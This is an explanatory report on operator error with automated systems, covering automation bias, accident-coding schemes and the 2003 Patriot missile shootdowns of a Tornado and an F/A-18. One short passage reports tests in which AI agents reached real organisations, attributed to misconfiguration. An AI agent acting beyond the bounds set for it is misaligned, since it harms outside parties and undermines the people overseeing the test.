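# Operator error with automated systems: what accident studies show and what training and procedures can do

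## What operator error means when a machine does most of the work

An operator is the person who runs, monitors or can override an automated system while it is in use, such as an officer at an air defence console, a watchkeeper on a ship's bridge, an airline pilot with the autopilot engaged, or the driver of a car that steers itself. Operator error is an action or omission by that person that helps cause an outcome nobody intended. The term does not by itself assign blame, though people often hear it that way.

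Once an investigator has established that an operator erred, they still need to find out why the error was likely in that job with that equipment, and whether the proposed remedy has ever worked. These questions need separate evidence, but after an accident people tend to answer them together, for example by saying that the crew was careless and should be retrained. A recording may show whether someone pressed the wrong button, but finding out whether the next person would press it too requires experiments or a look at other crews. To find out whether a retraining course works, someone has to compare people who took it with people who did not.

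### From running a process to supervising it

In supervisory control, a machine carries out the task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes when needed. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army published two years after Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft, traces the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's work on space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it by hand. Sheridan proposed that computers on board handle the moment-to-moment work while people on the ground tell them what to achieve. Air defence uses a similar split because threats approach too fast for a crew to work through every engagement unaided.

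Automated systems differ in how much they leave to the operator. On Sheridan's ten-level scale, the operator does everything at level one, and at level ten the computer acts alone and ignores the operator. At level five, the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. An operator who freezes therefore prevents the action at level five but allows it at level six.

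Hawley and colleagues use Sheridan's list of five functions that stay with the person in most automated systems. The operator monitors the automatic control, steps in when something looks wrong, learns from experience, instructs the computer by choosing its modes, limits and settings, and plans. Much of the planning and instructing happens before anything goes wrong, and an error in either can go unnoticed for a long time.

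*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the operator's job is harder than it looks. It is a short paper about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from cockpits. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them.

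One such task is to take over when the automatic control fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few actions, and the output rises or falls smoothly to the target. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when he takes over. He would do so when skill is most needed, since a process that requires manual control is probably already behaving abnormally. He will also have trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own correction.

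Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act within seconds of an alarm has no time to do this and has to decide with minimal information.

Bainbridge calls pure monitoring humanly impossible. She cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happened on it. Managers may make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone must still notice when an alarm has failed. When a firm installs a computer because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

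She bases her argument on other people's studies and some anecdotes, with no experiment of her own, and findings from vigilance laboratories may not apply to a busy console. But she makes predictions that can be checked against later accidents. The most specific is that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

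### The kinds of error

In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason sorted unsafe acts by what the person had intended. In a slip, the person intends the right action but does something else. For example, an operator means to silence one alarm and presses the button beside it. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a technician switches off a warning for a test and forgets to switch it back on. In a mistake, the person does what he planned, but the plan is wrong, as when an operator misreads a leak and decides to shut the wrong valve. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually with no wish to do harm, such as signing for a second check that nobody made because the queue was long.

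Automation probably changes the mix of errors that operators make. Hawley and colleagues use an existing division of human work into practised routine, rule-following and reasoning from knowledge, and observe that supervisory control automates most of the routine and much of the rule-following. The person still handles the situations that no rule covers. One would therefore expect fewer slips at the controls and a larger share of mistakes by people who become involved late in a situation they do not understand. Some slips will still occur because people still have to type in numbers.

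Four more terms describe problems specific to people working with automated systems. Complacency is checking the system less often than its reliability warrants. For example, after three years without trouble, an operator who used to read a gauge every ten minutes reads it once a shift, although the gauge is as likely to fail as ever. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, so that the person follows wrong advice or takes the lack of a warning to mean that all is well. A navigator with this bias steers by the position on the electronic chart and never looks for the buoy that should be there. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study of cars, airliners and air defence, warns that this bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors, so ignorance alone does not explain them.

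Mode confusion means believing that a system is in one operating state when it is in another. For example, a driver may think the cruise control is still holding the speed after a touch of the brake has switched it off. The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when a person responds slowly or wrongly after suddenly having to take over a task that a machine has been doing. A plant operator, for instance, may hear the automatic controller trip and spend the first two minutes finding out which valves it had already closed.

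These labels overlap, and a single accident may fit all four. They are also poor explanations when the accident is the only evidence for them. For example, it is circular to say that a crew missed a failure because they were complacent, and then to cite the missed failure as evidence of their complacency.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished three kinds of failure in the use of automation, extending responsibility beyond operators to designers and managers. Misuse is over-reliance on automation. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without properly considering the consequences for human performance, which can lead operators to both misuse and disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of misuse in the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in while a faulty navigation system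 took them off course. Their example of disuse is paper mill workers who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Training that teaches operators only to distrust the machine may lead them to reject useful automation, as the mill workers did.

### Why daily work rewards not checking

A sensible person can come to rely too much on a machine that rarely fails. In a hypothetical example, a system gives wrong advice once in 1,000 cases, and an operator sees 20 cases a day, so a failure occurs about once every 50 working days. An operator who accepts all the advice is right 99.9% of the time. If the failures are random, about two in three operators will encounter none in their first 20 working days (0.999^400 ≈ 0.67).

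If a proper check takes three minutes, checking every case takes an hour a day, and the operator finds one error for every fifty hours of checking. Operators therefore have an incentive to skip checks. They get through the queue faster, and on almost every day they would have found no error anyway.

A careful operator can make more errors than one who accepts all the machine's advice. Suppose she catches every piece of wrong advice but also overrules correct advice once in 200 cases. Over 1,000 cases she makes about five errors, where accepting all the advice would have produced one, so a manager who only counts errors would tell her to stop checking.

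An error count is a bad measure when some errors do far more harm than others. If the one bad case in 1,000 means an aircraft is shot down, it is worth fifty hours of checking to catch it. Real failures may also cluster in unusual conditions. A long clean record in ordinary conditions is then weak evidence of how the machine will perform when conditions change, but the operator has little other evidence.

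Complacency means checking a machine less than its reliability warrants, so an investigator who calls an operator complacent needs some estimate of how much checking was warranted. A missed failure does not provide that estimate, because an operator who checks one case in ten at random, as her employer asked her to, will miss about nine failures in ten.

Similar arithmetic explains disuse. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an alarm that sounds for every wrong case and for 1% of the right ones will sound about eleven times, and ten of those alarms will be false. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace many of them to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Bainbridge advised against planting artificial failures to keep operators alert, arguing that an operator who sees the computer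 fail more often will stop trusting it.

### How investigators arrive at a cause

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, states a probable cause and may also list contributing factors. This division matters because many readers look only at the probable cause. When the Royal Majesty ran aground in 1995 after a day or more off course, the NTSB included three things in the probable cause: the watch officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge, the company's failure to train them properly, and deficiencies in the system's design. Another board might have used the same facts but listed the training and design as contributing factors.

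Inadequate training is an example of a latent condition, which is a weakness in design, staffing, training or management that exists before the accident and makes an error more likely or more harmful. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which the psychologists Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell built on Reason's work, lets investigators record such weaknesses alongside the error. An analyst starts at the first of four levels, the unsafe act, such as a pilot moving the wrong lever, and works up to the preconditions (he was tired), unsafe supervision (his superior had rostered him for a fourth night in a row) and organisational influences (the service had too few crews).

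In *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006) applied the scheme to 221 drone mishaps that the US armed services had recorded over ten years, and found human causal factors in about 60% of them. Skill errors were more common in the Air Force, and violations were more common in the Army. Latent failures in organisation, supervision and working conditions contributed to more than half of all the mishaps, so drone crews alone did not cause the full 60%.

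Richardson, by contrast, coded drone accidents from 2008 to 2019 and placed most of the human-factors cases at the level of unsafe acts. The difference may reflect the aircraft and operators studied, but it may also reflect less detailed records, since a brief accident record lets an analyst code what the pilot did but little about how crews were scheduled. A reanalysis of one crash points to the second explanation. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues used HFACS to re-examine the 2006 loss of a large drone in Arizona, which followed a display failure and a botched transfer of control from one operator to another. They found many latent errors that the NTSB's report had not addressed.

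A rise in the share of mishaps attributed to human error can mean that people err more or that machines break less. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40% of Shadow drone mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021 to human error, up from 17% in the previous three years. The rate of mishaps in the middle severity classes nearly doubled while flying hours fell, so better machines are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Crews who fly less also practise less, which would fit Bainbridge's account of fading skill, but these figures alone are not enough to establish it.

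All of this coding assumes that two analysts with the same file would pick the same codes. *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (O'Connor and Walker, 2011) tested this assumption with the US Defense Department's version, which adds about 150 fine-grained "nanocodes" to the main categories. The 204 participants, all students on a military aviation safety course, worked in 30 groups, and each group coded the evidence from one of two real mishaps. Reliability was acceptable for only 56.9% of the nanocodes. The groups agreed mostly on which codes did not apply. Average agreement between groups reached 50% for 91.0% of the codes they rejected, but for just 14.6% of the codes they chose.

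The scheme's developers judged the wider evidence more favourably. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), a safety specialist at the Air Force Safety Center, objected in a letter giving his own view that the review had listed three studies as favourable when their good overall scores came from agreement on codes that plainly did not apply. Shappell replied that nanocodes are local additions and not part of HFACS itself, whose 19 categories should be judged separately.

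He has some evidence for those 19 categories. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) had 125 safety professionals who had just finished a two-day workshop sort 95 causal factors from real industrial accidents, and found the sorting reliable. But the participants were given the factors, five for each category, whereas an investigator must first decide what the causal factors were. Shappell's reply to Burnham lists that extra step among the methodological flaws that could explain the poorer results in some studies, but it is a large part of the work in a real investigation. It seems fair to give some weight to tallies of the broad categories and very little to tallies of the finest codes. According to Burnham, the Air Force stopped coding its less serious ground mishaps in October 2015 because the Defense Department's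 version of HFACS was unreliable.

Whatever scheme they use, investigators are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something ended to overestimate how foreseeable the ending was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 using accounts of historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. Readers who knew the outcome judged it more likely than readers who did not. After an accident, the one gauge out of forty that indicated the problem seems to have been obvious. Investigators can judge the operator more fairly by considering what the operator could see at the time and what other operators did with the same display when no accident followed.

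Accident files mostly leave out the days when operators caught the machine's failures. If operators catch 99 of every 100 failures and the hundredth ends in a crash, the file records only the crash. Someone reading it would conclude that people are the weak part of the system, even though they caught the other 99 failures. Accident records can show how operators fail but not how often, because nobody has counted the cases in which operators succeeded.

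Reports of minor incidents fill part of the gap. *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a NASA study, starts from the estimate that many small incidents with the same causes typically precede an accident, and notes that reports of such incidents were lacking for drones. The US Navy's Naval Safety Command tells its investigators to analyse near misses and minor mishaps as rigorously as severe ones, because the same latent failures are often present in both. This advice is sound, but the Air Force's decision on minor ground mishaps shows how hard it is to follow with an unreliable tool. Even a good incident reporting system will miss failures that operators correct within seconds and soon forget.

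### Errors that come before the watch begins

An error of supervision happens while the machine is running, when the operator overlooks a failure, misreads the mode or takes over badly. An error of set-up happens earlier, when somebody enters a wrong position or leaves a limit at the wrong value. Bainbridge notes that people under manual control often see the result of an action within seconds and correct themselves. When they set up automatic equipment without adequate feedback, they make the same types of error but do not find out. The person on watch may then notice nothing odd, even when monitoring closely, because the machine's behaviour matches its settings.

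In July and August 2026, Anthropic disclosed tests in which AI agents had reached real organisations, and Meta disclosed similar cases in August. Both companies blamed misconfiguration. By their explanation, whoever prepared the tests made the first human error, before there was anything to supervise. But this explanation comes from the companies themselves, and it does not cover why nobody caught the error before the tests began or while they ran.

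### What training and written guidance can aim at

Training gives people the knowledge and skill a job requires through instruction and practice. It mainly aims to reduce mistakes and the out-of-the-loop problem. A trained operator should understand the system well enough to diagnose a fault and have practised taking over from the machine often enough to do it quickly. Practice on the actual controls should also reduce slips and mode confusion.

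Armed forces add written guidance in layers. Doctrine sets out a force's official principles for how commanders are to use its units and weapons. It addresses the broadest mistakes, such as relying on an automatic mode in a setting it was not designed for. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) sit below doctrine and cover in more detail how to employ forces, which methods to use and the standard steps for a task. They address mistakes in particular situations, such as mistakes about which mode suits which threat or who must confirm an aircraft's identity before a crew fires.

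A standard operating procedure is a fixed, written sequence of steps for a task, such as a cockpit checklist. It mainly guards against lapses and set-up errors, since people can follow the list instead of relying on memory. Violations are harder to prevent with all these measures, because a person who breaks a rule on purpose usually knows the rule already. Supervisors can enforce the rule or find out why workers keep bypassing it.

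Bainbridge argues that procedures cannot cover every event, so designers count on the operator to fill the gaps. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She recommends practice, because classroom theory does not stick without exercises. A simple simulator is enough for learning how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. Operators cannot use a simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for working a problem out from what is known.

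Training is only one of several remedies. *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* describes a companion method to HFACS in which analysts look for five types of remedy, aimed at the organisation, the crew, the technology, the task and the physical environment. Operator training is a remedy aimed at the crew. It may still be the most necessary remedy when a machine is very reliable. Bainbridge concluded that operators who rarely have to step in may need the greatest investment in training, because the job itself no longer gives them any practice.

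## Patriot missile crews and the friendly aircraft they shot down in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based missile system for defending against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. Armed forces use the term "fratricide" for killing or shooting down their own or allied forces by mistake.

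Much of the public account comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and a co-author of the 2005 primer on supervisory control. He had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and he studied the shootdowns at the Army's request. The Army's inquiry reports are classified, so outsiders know them largely from what he has quoted. He is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on Patriot's automatic mode and the shootdowns seemed to prove him right.

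### Two ways to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to six launchers and a control van where two people run the engagement. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. When the radar picks up an object, software tracks and classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. These modes correspond roughly to levels five and six on Sheridan's scale. In both modes, the operator can still abort a missile in flight.

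*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none. The operator can switch it on or off and halt an engagement, but has few ways to influence the firing logic while it runs. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that this logic came from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Its designers could accept a high risk of error because it would fire only in a nuclear war. Patriot guards lower and more crowded airspace, where software is more likely to mistake one kind of object for another. Hawley calls the software brittle, meaning it performs badly in unusual or ambiguous cases.

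When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Analysts later disputed how well Patriot had performed, but by Hawley's account the Army left the war convinced that the automatic mode worked, despite anecdotal reports of near-fratricides. It then shortened crew training and let its crews become less experienced.

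Limiting the automatic mode to ballistic missiles protects friendly aircraft only if the software can tell the two apart. If it mislabels an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the system treats it as one, and the crew has only seconds to notice the error.

### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery tracked a Royal Air Force Tornado. The software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and would have threatened the battery. The US Air Force had operational control of Patriot units, but the rules allowed a battery to fire in self-defence. The battery fired and killed both of the Tornado's crew.

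The wrong label made the Tornado look like a threat and brought the engagement under the self-defence rule. Hawley calls the engagement permissible under the rules of the time, so in Reason's terms the crew's error was a mistake rather than a violation. They acted on a misunderstanding of what they were looking at. Hawley's accounts do not give the battery's firing mode at that moment. The crew would have either authorised the launch in semi-automatic mode or failed to stop it in automatic mode.

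Sources disagree on how long the crew had to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, quoted in Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), put it at about one minute. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different points, such as the first detection and the moment the label appeared. Even a minute is very little time for an operator to realize the software might be wrong if nobody has told him that it makes this kind of error.

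Nobody seems to have effectively warned these crews that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Operational tests before the war had revealed the problem, and Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre for the finding that the system could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army did not correct the fault or include it in operator training. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the units' tactics, techniques and procedures and their standard operating procedures did not cover these faults either. A crew could therefore have followed every written instruction and still have had no reason to doubt the system's classification.

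### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted each track checked again before a launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so somebody had to bring a launcher back to ready before it could fire. They could have returned to semi-automatic mode instead, but Hawley considers that mode inadequate against ballistic missiles.

This safeguard changed what a routine order meant. The table shows what happens when the software has classified a track as a target.

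| Firing mode | Launcher on standby | Launcher ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if the operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless the operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, a crew that brings a launcher to ready must still decide whether to fire. If the system is in automatic mode and a target is already on the screen, the same step launches a missile.

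About a week after the Tornado's loss, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding adds that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at the battalion command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

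The PAC-3, the newest type of Patriot missile, destroys its target by colliding with it, and near the end of its flight it switches on its own seeker to find the target. In this case there was no ballistic missile to find, but a Navy F/A-18 was nearby, and the missile hit it and killed the pilot. Hawley believes the crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

Hawley offers two explanations for the order. The tactical director may not have known that the batteries were in automatic mode (mode confusion), or he may have known but, under pressure, forgotten what the mode would do once the launchers were ready (a lapse). A clearer display of the mode would help with the first problem. Changing the order itself would help more with the second, for example by requiring the director to name the track and say whether to fire at it.

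The standby procedure gave commanders the pause they wanted, because nothing could launch until someone acted. But it turned a step that crews had known as preparation into the decision to fire. It was also less than two weeks old, so nobody can have practised it for long. A designer could have caught the problem by asking what each familiar order would do under the new procedure.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Getting that permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile attack allows. Hawley says that this in effect took Patriot out of the fight. There were no more fratricides, but Patriot did not fire again in that campaign and no more ballistic missiles came, so the campaign did not test whether the rule could protect friendly aircraft without letting an attack through.

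### Two in eleven

In his 2007 report, Hawley counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the campaign. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two (18%) were the fratricides. In his 2017 account, he describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, which must be a mistake, since he also says the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

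Ding gets 25% by counting three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. The extra incident happened two days after the Tornado was lost, when a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 and the pilot responded by firing a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt, and the Patriot crew did not shoot at anyone. Without this incident, Ding's count is also two in 11.

These rates are calculated per engagement, so the 18% is not a friendly pilot's chance of being shot down. Calculating that chance would require the number of friendly flights through airspace that Patriot covered. Ding reports that pilots feared flying there because the radars locked on to them so often, but he gives no count.

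Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise rate. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval around two in 11 would run from about 2% to 52%. The two losses happened days apart with similar equipment and crews trained the same way, so they were probably not fully independent, and the real uncertainty is larger. The Army still called the fratricide rate unacceptable.

### What the investigators blamed

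The Army's board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of high-level judgment. It called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to "such a limited standard" and wanted the Army to reconsider how much expertise operators need. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, identify this standard as Table VIII certification, the entry-level qualification for a Patriot crew. Experts the laboratory interviewed likened it to a learner's permit. A certified crew could handle situations in which things were what they appeared to be.

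Drills are a good way to teach a crew to set up its equipment, because the steps are the same every time. Hawley and Mares object that the Army taught air battles in much the same way. They draw on the psychologist Gary Klein's research into how experts decide under time pressure. An expert recognises a pattern of cues from earlier cases, recalls the action that went with it and imagines carrying it out before choosing it. By this account, a crew that has practised only with correctly labelled tracks has not learned to recognise a false one, so it will take a track labelled as a missile for a real attack and respond as it did in training.

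The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, focused more on the machine. In unclassified extracts from its report, it recommended moving from a fully automated approach towards one that gave operators more awareness and control. It also wanted crews to train with confusing scenarios and with surprises they hadn't been warned about. According to Ding, the board found that Patriot's equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly and that exercises had already exposed the problem. The board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it permanently.

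The Army Research Laboratory began its study in 2004 after Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He suspected that the operators had trusted the automation completely. Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They traced the problem to decisions others had made years earlier.

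According to the laboratory, designers first automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Tests then revealed classification errors, which developers did not fully fix and users did not prepare for. Meanwhile, the air defence branch encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, and it put inexperienced people in key positions. The laboratory concluded that by the time the war began, crews were likely to accept whatever the machine reported.

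This is better evidence of automation bias than a missed error alone would be. The lessons crews received, the branch's attitude to the machine and the unheeded test results all came before the shootdowns. But nobody appears to have measured how often crews questioned a track before the war, or how often they were right to do so. The laboratory also worked backwards from a known outcome, because a general had asked it how the branch had reached that point. Its account is plausible, but the available evidence does not show how much each cause contributed.

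### The reprimand

The Army board recommended that a general officer formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not terminating the engagement. The board judged that he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley, the only public source for this dispute, thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. He argued that the crews in both incidents had done what their training and their commanders had encouraged them to do. He does not say whether the Army issued the reprimand.

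The board may be right that the evidence was there, but it is unclear whether another tactical director with the same training would have recognised it while the missile was in the air. He would have had to realise that an order meant as preparation had caused a launch, doubt a track that the system had presented as a ballistic missile, and then abort, knowing that if the track was a real missile, it might kill the people he was defending. Researchers could test this by running the same sequence in a simulator with other directors who had not been told the outcome. Neither the board's published remarks nor Hawley's account mentions such a test.

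Hawley's defence, which rests on training and command attitudes, explains well why the director believed the track, but less well why he gave an order without taking account of the firing mode, since an operator's job includes knowing the state of his own weapons. But the board recommended the reprimand for the failure to abort, and it had itself condemned the Army's training standard for crews. If that standard was too low, reprimanding one officer would do little to help the next avoid the same mistake.

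### The attempt to retrain crews

In October 2004, the laboratory gave General Vane two main recommendations. The Army should redefine the operators' role so that soldiers actually made the firing decisions, and it should develop more expert crews. The laboratory then spent several years trying to turn the second recommendation into a training programme.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, divided the training into two parts. Crews would first gain routine expertise by practising ordinary air battles until they could handle them reliably. They would then develop adaptive expertise, the ability to cope when the machine is wrong or the situation fits no drill. The report also named three obstacles: crews had too little time to train before moving to other jobs, the branch's traditional methods were poor,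 and trainees had little motivation to become air defence professionals.

Hawley and Mares turned this scheme into practical advice for unit commanders in 2007. Crews should practise with realistic scenarios and get specific feedback after each one. Trainers should stop using a scenario after about three sessions with the same group, because trainees start to recognise it and play to win the exercise. Adding a false missile track or a mislabelled Tornado to the old course would not be enough, because these were examples of a wider class of surprises and the next one would probably look different. Hawley and Mares wanted operators neither to trust the system blindly nor to mistrust it entirely. They drew partly on the Navy's research into training after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

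They also cite the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. This is a general rule of thumb and was not derived from Patriot crews. By that estimate, an operator who gets ten hours of relevant practice a week would need nearly ten years, and few soldiers stay at one console that long.

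The laboratory observed crews trained without such a programme in 2006, when the Army tested new Patriot software called Post-Deployment Build 6. The software was meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in the war. The Army also tested a larger command post, because it had begun to doubt that two people in a van could still run an engagement. The test unit completed its scheduled training events from autumn 2005 onwards, but its crews did not reach the required level of performance. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still, in Hawley's words, "all-too-frequent".

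This result is not a fair test of the training the laboratory had recommended, because the unit had largely received the old kind. It is not a clean test of the software either, because when a poorly trained crew shoots down a friendly aircraft in an exercise, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether the crew or the software was at fault. Hawley also saw planners rewrite test events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the test less likely to show how the system would perform in a war.

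The Army Evaluation Center concluded that operators needed more training for the new software than the existing standard provided. Yet Hawley reports enormous pressure to approve the system on the promise that somebody would fix the problems later. The formal request to release the system mostly left out the problems with training and human performance.

Hawley traces part of the resistance to a gap in the Army's rules. When a test reveals a hardware fault, the programme manager must submit a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator follows its progress. If the fault is in training, the evaluator can only inform the commands responsible for training, which do not have to reply. Developers could therefore call a difficult human problem a training issue and expect someone else to deal with it. Hawley found that nobody had ever addressed most of the problems they had labelled this way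 over the previous 20 years.

The Air Defense Artillery School began work on a training fix, and one battalion took part in a demonstration of new methods using a reconfigurable simulator. Hawley called the demonstration a tentative first step. His report does not compare crews trained with the new methods to other crews, so it cannot show whether the methods reduced errors.

Seven years later, the Army still based Patriot training mainly on separate tasks. In *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research and observed current training for the Army Research Institute. They explain that the Army divided a mission into jobs, the jobs into tasks and the tasks into steps. This method produces a clear list of what to teach, but it takes each task out of context. An operator can pass every item on the list without learning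 how a crew should settle a disagreement about a doubtful track. Cobb and colleagues proposed adding an analysis of teamwork and expertise to the Army's usual method for deciding what to teach, and the Air Defense School agreed to try it on Patriot training.

According to Hawley's 2017 account, the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. The Army had added oversight to the chain of firing decisions, and trainees now practised incidents similar to those of 2003. Instructors showed them how to query the system to check a classification. But courses were not much longer, most changes were additions to old lessons, and routine personnel moves still took operators away before they became proficient. In tests of software upgrades, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script.

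Those continuing incidents suggest that the reforms had not solved the problem. The reforms may still have had some effect, but Hawley gives no error rates from before and after them. Crews might have become better at spotting the kinds of false tracks seen in 2003 while remaining poor at spotting new ones. That would fit his observation that they struggled most with situations they had not seen or trained for.

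### When a crew adds nothing

Hawley concludes from his 35 years with Patriot that the system is in effect fully automated when the crew supervising it lacks adequate training. The law had long required some automated defences to operate under "positive human control", but in his experience this meant little more than having a person at the console.

Human control improves the result only if the crew can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one better than chance. Suppose the software recommends firing at 100 tracks, five of which are friendly aircraft. A crew that approves every recommendation will shoot at all five, as the machine would have done alone. If the crew instead rejects half of the recommendations at random, it will spare two or three friendly aircraft on average but also let through 47 or 48 real threats. In 2006, Hawley and his colleagues similarly defined positive human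 control as a firing decision based on conscious reasoning instead of uncritical acceptance.

The Tornado case fits the claim well, because the software supplied a wrong label and the crew did not correct it. The F/A-18 case fits less well. A fully automatic system with its launchers ready would have fired at the false track by itself, so the outcome was the same as under full automation. But the launchers were on standby, and the system could not fire until the tactical director gave his order.

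The nine successful engagements don't show whether crews exercised real control, because an attentive crew and a crew that approved everything would both have fired at real missiles. A better test would be how many false or mislabelled tracks crews rejected during the war, but no public source gives that number. Hawley is right if they rejected almost none. If they rejected many, they were exercising real control, and the two shootdowns were failures of a check that mostly worked.

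The claim is also hard to disprove, because Hawley admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work, so one can always blame a crew's failure on inadequate training. He even says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, better training may reduce errors but cannot make the crew a dependable safeguard, and the Army would also have to change the machine or limit its use.

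### Ding's case against the software process

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, puts more weight on how the Army buys and develops its software. Military software has typically followed a waterfall model, in which officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end. Changing the design to fix a serious fault at that stage is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this process leads to confusing controls, leaves some weaknesses undiscovered and makes others too costly to fix.

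Ding offers this as an alternative to two established theories of accidents. Normal accidents theory holds that failures are inevitable in systems whose many parts interact in unexpected ways and whose problems spread quickly. The other theory holds that high-reliability organisations can manage such systems through expertise, practice and a willingness to learn from errors. Ding objects that both theories mainly address what happens after a system enters service, by which time contractors and procurement officials have already made many of the decisions that matter for safety.

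An earlier Patriot failure illustrates his point. In 1991, a Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Closer contact with the crews might have corrected that assumption. An instruction to restart the computer at regular intervals might have limited the error, which suggests that a written procedure can sometimes make up for a software fault until it is repaired.

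Ding has a strong case about the Tornado. Testers had found the classification problem before the war, and exercises had shown that Patriot was poor at telling friend from foe. He argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to override the system. Fixing the software would have protected the aircraft whoever was operating the system. But he also reports that the Army left the known fault out of operator training. Teaching crews about it would not have required a new contract or a redesign, and advance warning is most valuable when crews have no time to work out the problem themselves.

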